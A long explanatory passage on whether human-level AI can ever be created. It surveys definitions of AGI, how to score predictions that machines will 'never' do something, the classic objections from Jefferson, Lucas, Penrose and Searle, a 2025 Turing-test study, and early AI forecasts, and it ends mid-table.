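# Whether human-level AI will ever be created: the sceptics' arguments and the record of past predictions

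## What does it mean to say that AI will never be created?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what people need intelligence to do, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or diagnosing an illness. People have argued over whether a machine could ever match a human being at all such tasks since the 1940s, when the first electronic computers were built. Some philosophers, mathematicians and engineers said it would never happen. Others, including several founders of the field, said it was a decade or a generation away. Many people on both sides have been wrong.

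Serious people have said that AI will never be created, and some still do, though the claim sounds strange now that banks and schoolchildren use products labelled "AI". Part of the dispute is about words, because what these people deny depends on what they mean by "AI" and "never".

### What "AI" used to mean

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name. It started from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. So "AI" at first meant a machine with something like a person's intelligence. The early projects with that aim failed, as *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007) recounts, and in the 1970s and 1980s most researchers turned to special-purpose programs. They still called their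 work "AI", even when it was a chess program, so the original goal needed another name. Older writings mostly use "AI" in its first sense. Some newer ones do too, including *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), which has a footnote to warn readers of this.

The new label was "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, tells how it spread. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book, and the researcher Shane Legg suggested this one. (They learned later that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997.)

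Human-level AI, in the plainest sense, is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a typical person. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the current name for roughly the same goal, but it has no agreed definition or test. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines it as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), defines it as a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026), separates how general a system is from how good it is. The first large language models (neural networks that learn to predict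 text) were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman only at a narrow task. On this view, AGI requires only generality and so arrived some years ago, which other researchers dispute.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, thinks "human-level" is too loose a term to state a theorem about, because people differ enormously, there is no standard list of tasks, and nobody has said how much time or computing power the machine may use. That is a fair objection to a theorem, but a forecast needs less precision. If someone predicts that no machine will ever do the work of an ordinary accountant, most of us could tell if one did, and the vagueness would matter only in borderline cases.

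*Human-level* AI can also be confused with *human-like* AI. The first term describes how well a machine performs and the second describes how it does so, and *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) points out that either can occur without the other. A proof that computers cannot think the way people do would therefore leave open whether they can perform as well in some other way.

Superintelligence is a higher bar. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains at practically everything, including scientific creativity and social skills. Genewein and colleagues set the bar higher still, requiring a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. They limit those experts to the technology of 2010, because otherwise the experts could build a superintelligence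 and use it to solve the problem.

The "singularity" is a supposed process that would carry machines past all such bars. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) takes its core idea from the statistician I. J. Good. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. In the strict mathematical sense, a singularity requires growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. A quantity x that grows in proportion to its size (dx/dt = kx) stays finite at every date. If its percentage growth rate also rises with its size, say dx/dt = kx², then x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(kx₀). Genewein and colleagues note that people now use the word for any very fast take-off, and that in finite natural systems friction usually slows such growth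 into an S-shaped curve long before it reaches infinity.

So one can expect human-level and even superhuman AI and still reject the singularity. The computer scientist Toby Walsh is often listed among people who say "never", but he holds roughly this view. In his best-known paper, he predicts superhuman machines and doubts only that their intelligence will undergo runaway growth.

### Four things "never" can mean

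The strongest claim is that human-level AI is impossible in principle, however much money is spent and however fast chips become. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make it in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), calling AGI impossible and "not merely distant or difficult". The main theoretical reply is that brains are physical systems and computers can compute whatever physical systems do, so a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does. Anyone who makes the impossibility claim has to reject some step in this argument.

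A second claim grants the principle and denies the practice. Iris van Rooij and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), argue that creating human-like or human-level cognition is computationally *intractable*. A problem is intractable, loosely, when a computer could solve it given unlimited time but the time grows so steeply with the size of the problem that no realistic machine would finish. (Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, disputes the proof.)

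Other sceptics think human-level AI is possible but not with present methods, so they can still be optimistic about the long run. The physicist David Deutsch, for example, argued in 2012 that the laws of physics imply that AI must be possible, but that nobody will build it without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge.

The mildest claim is that human-level AI is far off. Sarma and colleagues report a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The two definitions gave answers 69 years apart, and even changes in the wording of the question can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years. A year earlier the two medians had been 2060 and 2164. A researcher who answers "2116" may sound like a sceptic to a company hoping for 2030, but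 is still predicting that human-level AI will be created.

People often confuse these claims. An argument that language models lack some ability shows, at most, that language models will never reach human-level AI, but people quote it as if it showed that no machine ever will. Summaries of the literature can also blur the difference. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) lists earlier work by Landgrebe and Smith among arguments that *current* methods cannot reach AGI, although in 2026 they were arguing that AGI is outright impossible. Anyone who judged them by that list would be judging a weaker claim than the one they now make.

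### Doing it and understanding it

Some sceptics question whether a machine could understand anything, and make no claim about what machines will be able to do. The famous example is John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. Searle imagined a program that answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker. He then imagined being locked in a room with the program written out on paper, following its instructions by hand and passing out the same answers. Searle knew no Chinese and would be alone in the room, so, he argued, nothing there would understand Chinese, and neither would a computer running the program.

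Searle's argument starts from a machine that performs as well as a person. Armstrong and colleagues stress that Searle put no limit on performance. Machines could do every job on Earth and his conclusion would still stand. This makes the term "strong AI" confusing, because some writers used it for what is now called AGI, while philosophers use it for the thesis Searle attacked, that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Goertzel gives that clash as one reason for preferring "AGI".

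The same split appears in current work. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) sets out Alexander Lerchner's argument against the idea that sufficiently sophisticated computation can be conscious. Lerchner also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, which holds that AGI may come within a decade. These positions are compatible, since Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, for example, leaves open whether a superintelligence has any experiences.

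The two questions are connected if understanding is necessary for performance. A sceptic who believes it is necessary is making a testable prediction that machines will fail at some task.

### How to score a "never"

Scoring a prediction requires saying what would show it right or wrong. A claim that machines will never do something can be shown wrong by a single machine that does it, but the fact that no machine has done it yet can't show the claim right.

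| The claim | What shows it right | What shows it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No machine will ever do X | No wait is long enough | One machine does X |
| A machine will do X one day | One machine does X | No wait is long enough |
| A machine will do X by the end of 2030 | X happens by then | 2030 ends without X |
| No machine will do X by the end of 2030 | 2030 ends without X | X happens by then |

A sound proof that human-level AI will never be created would settle the question immediately, which is one reason sceptics so often turn to logic and mathematics. Without a proof, creating human-level AI would refute the claim, but no period of failure to create it, however long, could confirm the claim.

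The failure rate of past "nevers" doesn't show how reliable the sceptics were, because a claim that no machine will ever do something is settled only when a machine does it. Suppose that in 1960 people made a hundred such claims, that ninety were true, and that machines have since done six of the other ten things. A historian who collects the settled cases finds six claims, all wrong. If instead only ten of the hundred were true and machines have done fifty of the other ninety things, the historian finds fifty claims, again all wrong. The failure rate among settled cases is 100 per cent whether the sceptics were mostly right or mostly wrong.

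A better count divides the refuted claims by all the claims made, which gives 6 per cent in one case and 50 per cent in the other. Even that gives only the minimum share of errors, because some of the remaining claims may be refuted later. It also requires a list that someone compiled without regard to how the predictions turned out, and such lists are rare. People remember the funny mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues open their discussion with a Boeing engineer who said of a plane that held ten people that nobody would ever build a bigger one. They also mention perpetual-motion machines, which have never worked and, according to physics, never will. Lists of amusing quotations leave out correct predictions like that one.

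When a dated forecast fails, people can mistake the missed date for evidence that AI will never be created. Good wrote in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent" machine was more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. None did, which is evidence about Good's timing but very little evidence about whether such a machine can exist. Strictly, "more likely than not" also allows for a miss. Judging stated odds fairly requires many forecasts, to see whether things called 60 per cent likely happen about 60 per cent of the time, a match called calibration. Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Knowing that enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty, Vinge tried to be more specific and gave a window, which is still open, saying it would be a surprise if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

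All of this assumes that the definition of X stays fixed. According to Musser, the field used to respond to each advance, from chess to chatbots, by redrawing the line between machine and human to keep them apart, whereas the leading AI companies now try to erase it. A sceptic who can decide after the event that chess never needed intelligence cannot be proved wrong, and neither can an enthusiast who can decide afterwards what counts as AGI.

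### Getting a prediction out of a philosopher

Armstrong and colleagues, whose paper is better known for finding dated AI forecasts little better than guesses, count any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. They sort predictions into four types:

1. Timelines and outcomes put a date on a milestone, such as a machine passing the Turing test (in which a judge, conversing by text, tries to tell a machine from a person) by 2000.
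2. Scenarios say what follows if certain conditions hold. If someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will result.
3. Plans say that a particular method will reach a particular goal, for instance that scanning a human brain and simulating the scan will produce AI.
4. Issues and metastatements concern obstacles to some or all approaches, or the field as a whole. Deutsch's demand for a new epistemology goes here, and so does every claim of sheer impossibility.

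Most claims that AI will never be created therefore belong to the last group, where it is often hardest to say what would prove a claim wrong. Armstrong and colleagues propose looking for the most reasonable testable claim in the argument, or in the intuition behind it, without strengthening or weakening that claim to suit one's own side.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because of Gödel's theorem. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a "Gödel sentence", which in effect states that the system cannot prove it. Lucas thought a human could see that a machine's Gödel sentence is true, but the machine itself could not. His argument is hard to test because it doesn't specify a task at which the machine must fail. Armstrong and colleagues extract a much weaker claim from it, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs.

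An argument against AI by Bruce Edmonds loses almost all its force when treated the same way. He used "no free lunch" theorems to show that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This still allows for a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet, which is the kind of AI people were worried about.

The philosopher may reject the claim that this method extracts, as Armstrong and colleagues admit. Even if the weak claim turns out to be true, it lends little support to the strong one. Advanced AIs could, for example, have endless trouble with self-reference and still match people at everything else.

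Searle's paper shows how much judgement it takes to extract predictions from a text. Armstrong and colleagues find three in it. The first is that progress on the gap between manipulating symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI. The second is that symbolic AI, the main approach at the time, in which programmers wrote explicit rules, would not succeed. The third is that a project using brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies what the mind does on an ordinary computer. In 2014 they marked the first two as correct, citing the field's move away from symbolic AI. That move is good evidence for the second prediction but weak evidence for the first, since researchers can abandon a method without any help from philosophy. They left the third open, and it has since become harder to score. Today's leading systems are neural networks, loosely modelled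 on the brain, but they run as programs on ordinary digital chips. Searle would have applied his argument to them as he did to other programs, while someone scoring the prediction from its wording alone might well call them brain-like.

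## Why did early critics hold that machines could not think?

On 9 June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, gave a lecture to the Royal College of Surgeons under the title *The Mind of Mechanical Man*. One of the first stored-program computers had started running at Jefferson's own university the year before, and newspapers were writing about "electronic brains". Jefferson disliked this way of talking. When we hear people say that wireless valves think, he remarked, "we may despair of language". (Valves were the glass tubes that did the switching in early computers.)

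Geoffrey Jefferson said he would accept that a machine equalled a brain only when it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and knew that it had done so. Anyone can check whether a machine writes sonnets, but there is no agreed way to check whether it felt anything while writing them. With most of the early critics, it matters a great deal whether they meant the performance or the feeling behind it.

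Jefferson also had moral worries. *Machines will think* (Gonçalves, 2020) quotes his fear that comparing thought to machinery would serve harmful political dogmas and erode religious belief. Alan Turing, who was working on the Manchester computer, was less solemn. He told *The Times* that the research would aim to find out how far the machine "could think for itself", though this was in no way the laboratory's official purpose, according to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*. He also told the press that a sonnet written by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine, according to OUPblog.

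### Turing's game and the shorter objections

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game that became the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man who pretends to be a woman and a woman who tries to help the interrogator, and has to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing's friend Robin Gandy said that Turing intended the paper less as a contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda" to make people take the possibility of thinking machines seriously.

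Turing allowed only digital computers into the game. This was not a severe restriction, because a digital computer is *universal*, meaning that with enough storage, enough speed and the right program, it can imitate any other machine that moves in distinct steps. Universality removed an old reason for believing that machines could never think. In 1637 Descartes had argued that no machine could behave sensibly in every situation. Gonçalves explains that Descartes thought each mechanism was limited to a single function, but a universal machine acquires a new function whenever someone gives it a new program.

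Turing answered nine objections to the idea that machines could think. The theological objection is that God gives souls only to people. Turing replied that this limits God's power, since God could give a soul to a machine if he saw fit. The "heads in the sand" objection is that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope they are impossible. Turing thought people who felt this way needed consolation more than refutation.

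Another objection was that nerves vary continuously while digital computers move in steps. Turing answered that a digital computer could still give the right sort of answer. If a continuous machine gives slightly varying values for pi, a digital one can choose at random among values such as 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15, in suitable proportions, and the interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

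The argument from informality holds that people can't be machines because no rulebook tells them what to do in every situation, such as when a traffic light shows red and green together. (The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later built a much longer case on similar ground.) Turing replied that this confuses the rules people consciously follow with the laws of nature that govern their bodies. People could lack a complete set of rules and still obey such laws. He added that we can't conclude there are no such laws just because nobody has found them. To illustrate, he described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to work out the program from its replies.

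The ninth objection was based on telepathy. Turing thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was "overwhelming", though that opinion has not lasted. He suggested putting the players in a telepathy-proof room.

### The argument from consciousness

Turing treated Jefferson's words about the sonnet as the best statement of the argument from consciousness, which holds that a machine that feels nothing does not think, however well it writes. Turing replied that, taken strictly, this means one can be sure that a machine thinks only by being that machine, and the same is true of another person. Most of us avoid this conclusion by following the "polite convention that everyone thinks".

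Turing expected Jefferson to accept the kind of test used in oral examinations to find out whether a student has understood something or merely memorised it. Suppose a machine has written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss the machine as "an easy contrivance" if it could keep answering like this.

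I think Jefferson had a better escape than Turing allowed.

People credit one another with feelings partly because of conversation, but also because they have similar bodies and brains and came into the world in the same way. A computer shares none of this, so Jefferson could doubt that a machine had feelings without doubting that his neighbours did. But that doubt would no longer imply any limit on what machines can do, since a machine that wrote good sonnets and defended them under questioning would have met the part of his condition that can be tested.

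### The argument from disabilities

Other critics granted that machines would do many things but held that certain things would always be beyond them. Turing collected examples of such claims, including that machines would never be kind or funny, know right from wrong, fall in love, make a mistake, learn from experience, enjoy strawberries and cream, or produce anything really new.

Turing noted that people usually offered no support for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen. Those machines were ugly and could each do only one job, so people assumed that all machines must be like that. Turing thought many of the limits came simply from a lack of storage. Until recently, very few machines had been able to store even a thousand digits, and a machine with so little storage could not behave in many different ways.

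He replied that if an interrogator hoped to unmask the machine by its perfect arithmetic, a programmer could have it make a few deliberate errors. The claim that machines cannot make mistakes also depends on confusing two kinds of error. An *error of functioning* happens when a part breaks. An *error of conclusion* happens when a machine in perfect order prints something false, as it might if it drew general conclusions from limited evidence. A machine could also be the subject of its own thought, he argued, by helping to write its own programs or predicting the effects of changes to itself.

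Turing admitted that building a machine to enjoy strawberries would be idiotic, but he didn't think the example entirely frivolous, since people make friends partly through shared pleasures. He also noticed that critics were rarely impressed when shown how a machine could do something they had said it could not do, because they thought a mechanical method rather base. They were then no longer predicting that the machine would fail and had returned to the argument from consciousness.

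### Lady Lovelace's objection

In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote a memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that this fairly described the evidence she had but did not prove that later machines would have the same limits. The Engine was universal, so if any digital computer could think for itself, the Engine could have too, given enough storage and speed.

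Critics had since sharpened Ada Lovelace's remark into the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by a teacher. Against the claim that machines never take us by surprise, he reported that they surprised him all the time, often because he had calculated carelessly. He thought the deeper mistake was to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it; a programmer can write every rule and still not know what the program will do.

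Turing's fullest answer to Lovelace was the learning machine. He guessed that a program able to play the imitation game would need about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would take fifty years to write it, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". As a quicker method, he proposed writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it, partly through signals of reward and punishment. The teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside the pupil. Lovelace's description of a machine that does what we know how to order it to do fits such a machine badly, because its builders don't know how to order most of what it ends up doing. Programmers make today's large language models in roughly this way, by training them instead of writing out their knowledge rule by rule.

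### The 1952 broadcast

In January 1952 the BBC brought Turing and Jefferson together with the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Their discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing, Braithwaite and colleagues, 1952), had about 100,000 listeners, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Just over half of the listeners the BBC polled gave it an A or better. One thought it was sad to hear such learned men wasting 45 minutes.

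Jefferson now put less weight on sonnets and more on ordinary life. He argued that people's thinking is affected by worrying about taxes, getting hungry and losing their tempers. He wanted to see a machine reject a program because it was offended. Newman pointed out that he could easily make a machine print "I don't like your programme", but that Jefferson would call this a childish trick, and that it was hard to pin down what more Jefferson wanted.

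Braithwaite had a more testable worry, about what a machine could do regardless of whether it feels anything. He thought people can learn from experience in general because their appetites shift their attention from one thing to another. A machine without anything like appetites might be able to learn only the particular tasks that someone set it.

Jefferson also said that ever since Descartes, people had been promising an artificial replica of man in three or four years, or perhaps fifty. Newman, who was mostly on Turing's side, said the Manchester computer would take thousands of millions of years to find the best move in chess by working through every possible game. He was right that exhaustive search was hopeless for chess, but he also said engineers were most unlikely ever to make machines more than a thousand or two times faster, and an ordinary laptop is now millions of times faster.

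Newman suggested that a machine would have begun to think when it could solve mathematical problems for which no method was known, by having promising ideas instead of trying things at random. He believed everyone would then agree that it was thinking. AI systems solved several famous open problems in 2026, but people still disagree about whether they think.

### Two forecasts for two tests

In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years a machine would fool an average interrogator at least 30 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning. Some commentators have misreported the figure as 70 per cent. In the broadcast, Newman supposed that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance "with no questions barred". Turing replied, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say."

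He had changed the test in the meantime:

| | 1950 | 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | An average interrogator | A jury with no expert knowledge of machines |
| Contestants | A machine and a person together | One at a time, sometimes a person |
| Time | Five minutes | No stated limit |
| Standard | The interrogator is right at most 70 per cent of the time | The machine takes in a "considerable proportion" of the jury |
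| Forecast | About 2000 | 2052 at the earliest |

Jack Copeland, in an introduction to Turing and colleagues, argues that the test is harder for machines when judges see contestants one at a time, because judges who are determined not to be fooled start calling people machines. In a contest of this kind in January 2000, judges mistook people for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a person. The result also suggests that Turing's forecast for 2000 failed, although the contest's format was less favourable to the machine than the one in his forecast.

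For a long time, the second forecast looked more likely to be right. An OUPblog post from around the end of 2017 still found nothing in the progress since 1952 to cast doubt on "at least 100 years".

### The test in 2025

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the two-contestant version of the test. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen, then chose which was the person. They analysed 1,023 games.

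Three of the systems were large language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. The fourth was ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, included to check that the interrogators were paying attention. Some of the models received only background information and brief instructions to pass as human. Others also received the persona of a shy nineteen-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and rarely writes more than five words. The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators took the machine for the person. Random guessing would give 50%.

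| System | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

With the persona, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four. Turing's 1950 standard was only 30 per cent, which both models reached even without the persona. ELIZA came within a few points of that standard among the Prolific participants, though partly because some people thought an AI would never be so rude.

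In Jones and Bergen's study of the Turing test, interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a contestant was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, and they treat it as one piece of evidence about intelligence among others.

Turing's first forecast therefore came true about 25 years late. Whether the second was right depends on how we read it. If he was predicting when a machine would stand any chance, he was too cautious by at least 27 years. If he meant that a machine would hold out against a jury with unlimited time, five-minute conversations are too short to test the forecast. He also underestimated the storage these machines would need. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up more than three thousand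 times his estimate even at eight binary digits each.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The remaining objection on Turing's list is mathematical. It rests on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931, and it later became the best-known attempt to *prove* that minds are not machines.

A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules of proof so explicit that a machine can check every step. Let F be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel found a way to code statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers can also describe what F proves. He used the code to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when F does not prove G. The reasoning then goes as follows:

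1. Suppose F proves G. F can also check that this proof exists, and so it proves the denial of G as well. F is then inconsistent.
2. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G.
3. G is true exactly when F does not prove it. So if F is consistent, G is true.

Adding G to the axioms doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence of its own. A second theorem is that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The reasoning above can be carried out in F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which we have just seen it cannot do.

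In 1961, Lucas applied Gödel's incompleteness theorem to minds. A computer that produces mathematical truths by fixed rules corresponds to some formal system F. If F is consistent, the computer cannot prove F's Gödel sentence, G, but a person who follows Gödel's proof can see that G is true. Since the same holds for any computer, Lucas concluded that no computer is an adequate model of the mind.

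Turing had already replied to an argument like this in 1950. He wrote that nobody had shown that human intellects are free of such limits, and that people give wrong answers too often to feel very superior. He added that a person who beats one machine in this way has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas replied to this last point that, to show he is not a machine, he only has to beat each machine that someone proposes as a copy of him, one at a time.

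Newman had raised another difficulty at a Manchester seminar in 1949. According to the notes, *The Mind and the Computing Machine* (Turing and others), he told the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi that a machine can also produce Gödel sentences, because they follow from a definite rule. Lucas could reply that a machine with this rule built in is a new machine, with a new Gödel sentence. But I. J. Good argued that a person who tries to stay ahead through ever more complicated systems also eventually loses track.

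Mortimer Taube, an American information scientist, published a looser version of this argument in his 1961 book *Computers and Common Sense*. Taube argued that computers can handle only what people can express formally, and that if even mathematics can't be completely formalised, ordinary thought and language surely can't be either. This doesn't follow, because we can't infer how well a program can translate a letter from the fact that no single formal system captures all of arithmetic.

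#### Where critics think it fails

The most common criticism is that steps 1 to 3 show only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that much itself. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that to do better than the machine, a person has to know that F is consistent. This may be easy for a simple system, but nobody has explained how we would know it for a system complicated enough to match a human mind. Even experts misjudge much simpler systems. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years on one that seemed to him plainly sound, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902.

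Lucas replied that people are consistent in the relevant sense because they correct their contradictions when they notice them, whereas a formal system that contains a contradiction can prove any statement.

This reply assumes that a computer must treat its own output as a formal system treats theorems, but a real program need not. Turing's two kinds of error can occur separately, so a chatbot's processor can carry out every multiplication correctly while the chatbot prints a false sentence and contradicts it a minute later. The chatbot doesn't then print every possible sentence, and it may even correct itself, much as Lucas says people do. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can *prove*, not what a fallible program can guess, test and revise. Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that the theorems rule out a machine that is both infallible and intelligent, but leave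 open how intelligent a machine can be if it makes mistakes.

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew a weaker conclusion from the argument. He suggested that a person might be a machine but be unable to know which one, and so be unable to construct their own Gödel sentence and see that it is true.

#### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concludes that mathematicians do not find out what is true by following any procedure they could know to be sound. Since he also thinks minds depend on brains, he infers that the physics of the brain includes something no computer can calculate.

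Penrose replies to all three criticisms. He says that mathematicians can recognise and correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they can establish in principle once they have done so. The argument also applies to programs that learn or make random choices, he says, because a computer can simulate the learning and imitate the randomness well enough for the purpose. He finds it hard to believe that natural selection gave our ancestors a sound but unknowable procedure for advanced mathematics, which they had no use for. And if engineers built a machine with such a procedure, they would know the rules they had used to build it and could apply Gödel's reasoning to those rules.

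The reply about mistakes doesn't resolve the main difficulty. We can correct the errors we find, but we may not find them all, or know when we have. The reply about engineers is also doubtful, since they can know how a program was trained without knowing whether everything it concludes is true.

The 1994 book adds an argument meant to avoid some of these problems. Suppose I know that I am F. I trust my own mathematical reasoning, so I believe that F, together with the assumption "I am F", leads only to truths. I can then see that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true. But the enlarged system contains everything I used to reach that conclusion, and it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose concludes that I am not F.

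The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the contradiction comes from the reasoner's certainty that it is sound. This certainty can lead any reasoner into contradiction, whether or not it is a machine, so the contradiction is not evidence that the reasoner isn't a machine. Penrose answered that his argument requires this certainty only for a restricted class of statements about numbers, but most logicians remain unconvinced.

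Penrose, like Lucas, names no task at which every machine must fail. Proving Goodstein's theorem, a true statement about certain sequences of whole numbers, is not such a task. A program limited to the standard axioms of arithmetic cannot prove it, but people prove it with the stronger axioms of set theory, and a programmer can give the program those axioms too.

### What the Chinese room predicts

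Searle argued, without relying on a theorem, that running the right program is not enough for understanding. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows a program and answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker. Searle held that a program handles symbols only by their shape, while understanding requires that the symbols mean something to whoever uses them. Polanyi had said something similar at the 1949 seminar, where he placed meaning outside any system that we can formalise.

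Many critics reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and slips of paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head. The man would then be the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. Critics respond that his head might then contain a second process that understands Chinese, and that he would know no more about it than about the workings of his own nerves.

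Others suggested putting the computer in a robot, so that its symbols connect to the things they stand for. Searle replied that the signals from the robot's cameras would reach the man as more meaningless symbols. He thought a program that instead simulated every nerve cell of a Chinese speaker would copy the pattern of the brain's activity but not the brain's power to produce a mind. This last reply depends on what gives the brain that power, a question Searle left for biologists to answer.

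John Searle denied that a computer could understand solely because of the program it runs. He accepted that some machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine, and he allowed that an artificial device with the brain's causal powers would understand as we do.

People still use the Chinese room argument when they discuss what AI will be able to do. For example, *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) uses it, among many other considerations, to argue that present kinds of neural network will never lead to AGI, however large they grow. But the argument supports a conclusion about performance only if one assumes that a system without understanding will eventually reveal that lack in its answers. Searle's story doesn't support this assumption, because the man's answers in it are perfect.

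## What did the first AI researchers promise?

While philosophers argued over whether machines could think, a few researchers in the United States were writing programs that proved theorems and played games. Several of them publicly predicted how far they would get and by when. People now cite these predictions as proof that AI researchers are bad at predicting dates, but they usually quote only one line, and some of the predictions read differently in the original.

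### A summer at Dartmouth

In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people should spend two months studying artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" towards at least one of these goals by working together for a summer.

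This was a fairly modest promise, and nobody really tested it, because the group never worked together. McCarthy, in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), recalled that the Rockefeller Foundation gave them half the money they had asked for and that most people came only for short periods, which didn't all overlap. Participants brought results from only two working programs, one by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw that proved theorems in logic, and one by Arthur Samuel that learned to play checkers (draughts). Nobody wrote a report on the summer. McCarthy thought the summer mattered mainly because it gave the field a name and a declared goal.

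The four proposers also admitted that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought "the major obstacle" was that people couldn't write programs to make full use of them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”* that only a handful of digital computers existed then, and none had more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory. The IBM 701, which Armstrong and colleagues take as their example, had 73,728 bits. The language model LLaMa-3.1-405B needs about 44 million times as much. The proposers were right that nobody knew how to write the programs, but better programs alone could hardly have closed a gap of that size.

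### Simon's four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet in Pittsburgh for operations researchers, who use mathematics to help organisations make decisions. He had written the talk with Newell, and it appeared the next year as Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Simon told the audience that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this. But he named four narrower things that he expected within ten years:

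| By 1967 | When it came true |
|---|---|
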